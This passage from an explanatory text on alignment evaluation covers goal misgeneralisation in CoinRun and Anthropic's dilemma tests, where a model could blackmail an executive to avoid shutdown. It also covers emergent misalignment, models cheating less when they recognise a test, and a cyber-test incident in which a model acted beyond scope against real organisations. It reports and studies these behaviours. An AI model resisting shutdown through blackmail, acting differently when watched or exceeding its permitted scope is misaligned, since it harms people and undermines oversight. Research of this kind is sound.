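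The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This was one of the first demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. This may be more dangerous than a *capability failure*, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to bring about a bad result.

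The share of coins collected is a poor measure of which goal an agent has learned. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the way. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, which could explain the 3.6-point difference. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

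As with conflict images, the tester should count three outcomes.

| Outcome when the coin has moved | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The agent gets the coin | The intended goal, or a coin that lay in the way |
| The agent reaches the end without the coin | The wrong goal, with skills intact |
| The agent dies or gets stuck | A capability failure, which leaves the goal unclear |

An agent can hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it. This is a fairer baseline than random jumping if the imagined agent survives as well as the real one. Even agents that had only ever found coins at the end of a level missed the moved coin less often than the imagined agent would, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

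"Go to the end" could mean moving right or seeking the wall where the coin used to be. To tell these apart, the researchers used a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 trials, the agent went through it and kept moving right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different shortcut. It gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values.

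Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Let τ be the path an agent takes, R a possible goal and d a simple policy with no goal. The tester computes the probability of the path under a mixture of goals and under a mixture of simple policies:

p_goal(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R)  and  p_simple(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d),

where η is the weight the tester gives each possibility in advance. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and, on average, p_goal is greater than p_simple. They tried this on a small grid. When an agent walked efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, its path was about 8 million times more probable under the mixture of goals. When an agent got lost after a change of starting point, the simple policies explained its path slightly better. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with sensible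 weights, which is easy to write for a grid and very hard for a complex environment.

### Varying the coin's position in training

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and randomising more levels helped further. In those levels, an agent that runs to the end can miss the coin, so training no longer rewards both goals equally.

This is a good way to train an agent, but an agent trained on randomly placed coins has already seen the shift, so the test becomes much closer to a held-out test. The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is better evidence of strong generalisation, because its agent trained only with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level and then coped with coins anywhere.

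The amount of variety needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they spread the cheese over a larger and larger region around that corner, the agents kept relying on its location until the region was quite large.

Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, offer a different remedy. Their proprietary program compared new levels with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, from which a person could choose the right one. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. But it had explored and practised on levels with moved coins, although without being told the true reward, so its score isn't comparable with that of an agent that had never seen such a level.

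### Fictional dilemmas for Claude

For a language model, the intended solution may be a broad way of behaving, such as refusing to harm people in pursuit of an assigned goal. Anthropic tests this with fictional dilemmas in which the model acts as an agent with tools and a strong goal, and has an unethical way to achieve that goal. In one story, the model learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the executive. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

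In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to resist these temptations. They first had the model respond to thousands of similar dilemmas and trained it on the responses that avoided the unethical option. For another version, they added instructions that led the model to discuss its values in its responses, then removed the instructions before training. In a third set, called "difficult advice", a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

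| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Unethical actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods do equally well on this test, but difficult advice needs far less text. In a separate set of automated audits, which cover a broader range of misbehaviour, the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall result. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits.

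A model trained on thousands of dilemmas could pass the dilemma test by following either "act ethically" or "when a story offers an obvious temptation, decline it". The test is close to a held-out test for this model, so it cannot show which rule the model learned. The same test is out-of-distribution for a model trained only on advice, which has had no practice at declining temptations of its own. A score of 1% is therefore much stronger evidence of good behaviour for the advice model than for the dilemma model.

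To compare the methods fairly, the researchers needed an evaluation far from both training sets. The table gives rough judgements of distance, not measurements.

| Training material | Distance from the dilemma test | Distance from the audits |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas | Small: the model has a goal, tools and a temptation | Large for most scenarios |
| Difficult advice | Large: a person has the dilemma and the model only talks | Large, but smaller for any audits that involve advising a user |
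| Documents and stories about well-behaved AI | Very large: often no user and no task | Very large |

If many of the audits are conversations with users, part of the advice model's advantage could come from having been trained on more similar material. Breaking down the results by type of scenario would help to settle this.

The effectiveness of training data depends on more than its distance from the test. In the last step of the pipeline for difficult advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of unethical actions was 19% instead of about 1%, although the advice was just as far from the test. Good reasons in the answers made a large difference in both kinds of data.

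Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, also generalised, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This experiment used a different starting model, so these figures can't be compared with the 22% and 1% above. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a story about cancer research, a detail that should not matter. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option significantly more often when the name was not Claude. They suspect that the model then drew on science fiction about dangerous machines instead of its safety training. A test that always used the name Claude would not have revealed this difference.

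Contamination cannot explain the experimental results, because the models had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the dilemmas, but contamination is harder to rule out for newer models. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases, while every model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had both trained on similar dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from those dilemmas it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not had that training, though the two models also differ in other ways.

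New scenarios continue to reveal failures that the old ones miss. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Although training on dilemmas had too little effect on behaviour elsewhere, narrow training can also affect it too much. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, makes a language model misbehave on unrelated tasks.

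*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers in a general evaluation from 0% to 40.7%. Testing the model on held-out questions from the same financial data would show only whether it had learned to give risky financial answers, not whether its answers on other subjects had changed.

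A narrow test can also make a fix look better than it is. The researchers tried to correct the model with two versions of *steering*, which changes the model's internal activations as it writes, in this case to make it more honest.

| Model | Honesty score | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0% |
| After risky financial data | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Steered, version 1 | 79.4% | 24.2% |
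| Steered, version 2 | 74.6% | 20.8% |

Both steered models did better than the original on the honesty test, but more than a fifth of their answers in the general evaluation were still misaligned.

The damage also varies from question to question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven. If the damage affects one kind of question in ten, a tester who picks eight kinds at random has a 43% chance of missing it, and one who picks 30 still has a 4% chance. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests the unevenness is at least partly systematic, and such predictions might one day help testers choose questions.

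### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It creates a distribution shift between tests and *deployment* (real-world use) because tests contain signs that they are tests. A model could follow the rule "behave well when this looks like a test" and pass every test it recognises.

The classifier two-sample test uses the same idea, with the model itself as the classifier that tells test situations from real ones. But a model that can tell them apart may still act the same way in both, just as a network that can recognise a hospital may not use that information to diagnose pneumonia. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both whether models can distinguish test situations from real ones and how readily they do so unprompted.

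Recent figures for evaluation awareness are high, but they measure different things. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a new model, gives 43% for the same model, as cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Forkast reports a figure of 16% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from the testing organisation Apollo Research.

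| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release (AISI) | The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Internal signs of awareness connected to a concrete choice | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Apollo Research) | The model put its awareness of an alignment evaluation into words | 16% |

The tests and definitions differ, so the sixfold gap in the table does not mean that Mythos 5.2 is six times as aware as GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons within one method are more useful. Anthropic's figure has risen, having been 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Apollo's figure has fallen from 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5, but this may not mean that awareness has fallen, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

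None of these figures shows how much a safety score would change if the model did not recognise the test. Suppose a model recognises a share q of test runs, and misbehaves at rate r₁ when it does and r₀ when it doesn't. The measured rate is

m = q r₁ + (1 − q) r₀.

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its rate of misbehaviour in deployment is r₀, assuming the situations are otherwise alike. With m = 1% and q = 96%, r₀ could be 1%, if awareness makes no difference, or as high as 25%, if the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. With q = 43%, the maximum is about 1.8%. A higher awareness rate makes a larger error possible but doesn't show that there is one. As cheema points out, Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect.

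An experiment can estimate the effect by changing only what the model believes about the situation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick study, which its author calls very tentative, that told models a task tempting them to cheat was part of a benchmark. Adding this line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports an effect in the same direction from earlier work at Apollo Research, where suppressing models' awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect.

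Other tests make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models whose output most often misidentified the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

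In the comparison with real use, the difference may arise simply because the test items are harder. The experiment with stated purposes is stronger evidence because the tasks stayed the same. It suggests that testers should record both whether a model recognises a test and what it infers the test is measuring.

In cybersecurity tests by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs it took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the evaluation.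 The better scores alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

One remedy is to make the test resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an OpenAI method in which a new model continues real conversations that have had identifying details removed. This should give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But the conversations come from a recent deployment, so they are close to a held-out sample of present use. They contain few examples of rare dangers and none of uses that people haven't invented yet. Artificial scenarios can cover those, but a model may recognise them as tests more easily. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with simulated deployment, monitoring of real use and audits that actively search for failures.

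### When people disagree about the right behaviour

The right goal in CoinRun is clearly to get the coin, but Langosco and colleagues built another maze in which the right goal is unclear. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow objects, so whether this result is a failure depends on which the designers wanted.

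Safe behaviour raises the same problem with more at stake. Lynch and colleagues count coaching whistleblowers as a failure, but someone who thinks the wrongdoing is serious might want a model to do it. In an example from the difficult-advice data, the security architect of a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude discusses the risks but declines to recommend a number, because it thinks the grid's own staff and leaders should decide. People would disagree about whether this is proper restraint or unhelpfulness. Anthropic uses its constitution to settle the question, but another developer could choose differently.

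People can also agree that an action was bad but disagree about what kind of failure it was. In a forum discussion, *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, one commenter sees an incident involving GPT agents as more clearly an alignment failure than several involving Claude, partly because the GPT agents did not seem to be acting on important false beliefs. Suppose an agent attacks a real computer while wrongly believing that the computer is simulated. Better information might prevent the next attack if the belief was an honest mistake, but not if the agent would have attacked anyway. A tester can check which is the case by repeating the scenario in a sealed environment and giving the agent clear evidence that the target is real.

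Some tests avoid part of the disagreement by measuring consistency. People who disagree about the best response to a dilemma can still agree that the response should not depend on the AI's name. Under Claude's constitution, Claude should likewise behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. However, a model that always resorts to blackmail would pass a consistency test, so testers also need scenarios with a right answer.

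Evaluators can identify disputed scenarios by asking several people to judge each scenario independently before any model sees it. Suppose the judges agree on 80 scenarios out of 100, and a model acts as they recommend in 76 of them. In the 20 disputed scenarios, it follows the developer's policy 12 times. A combined score of 88% would count the developer's view as the right answer even where the judges disagree. It is clearer to report 95% on the agreed scenarios and describe separately what the model did in the disputed ones and whose policy that matched.
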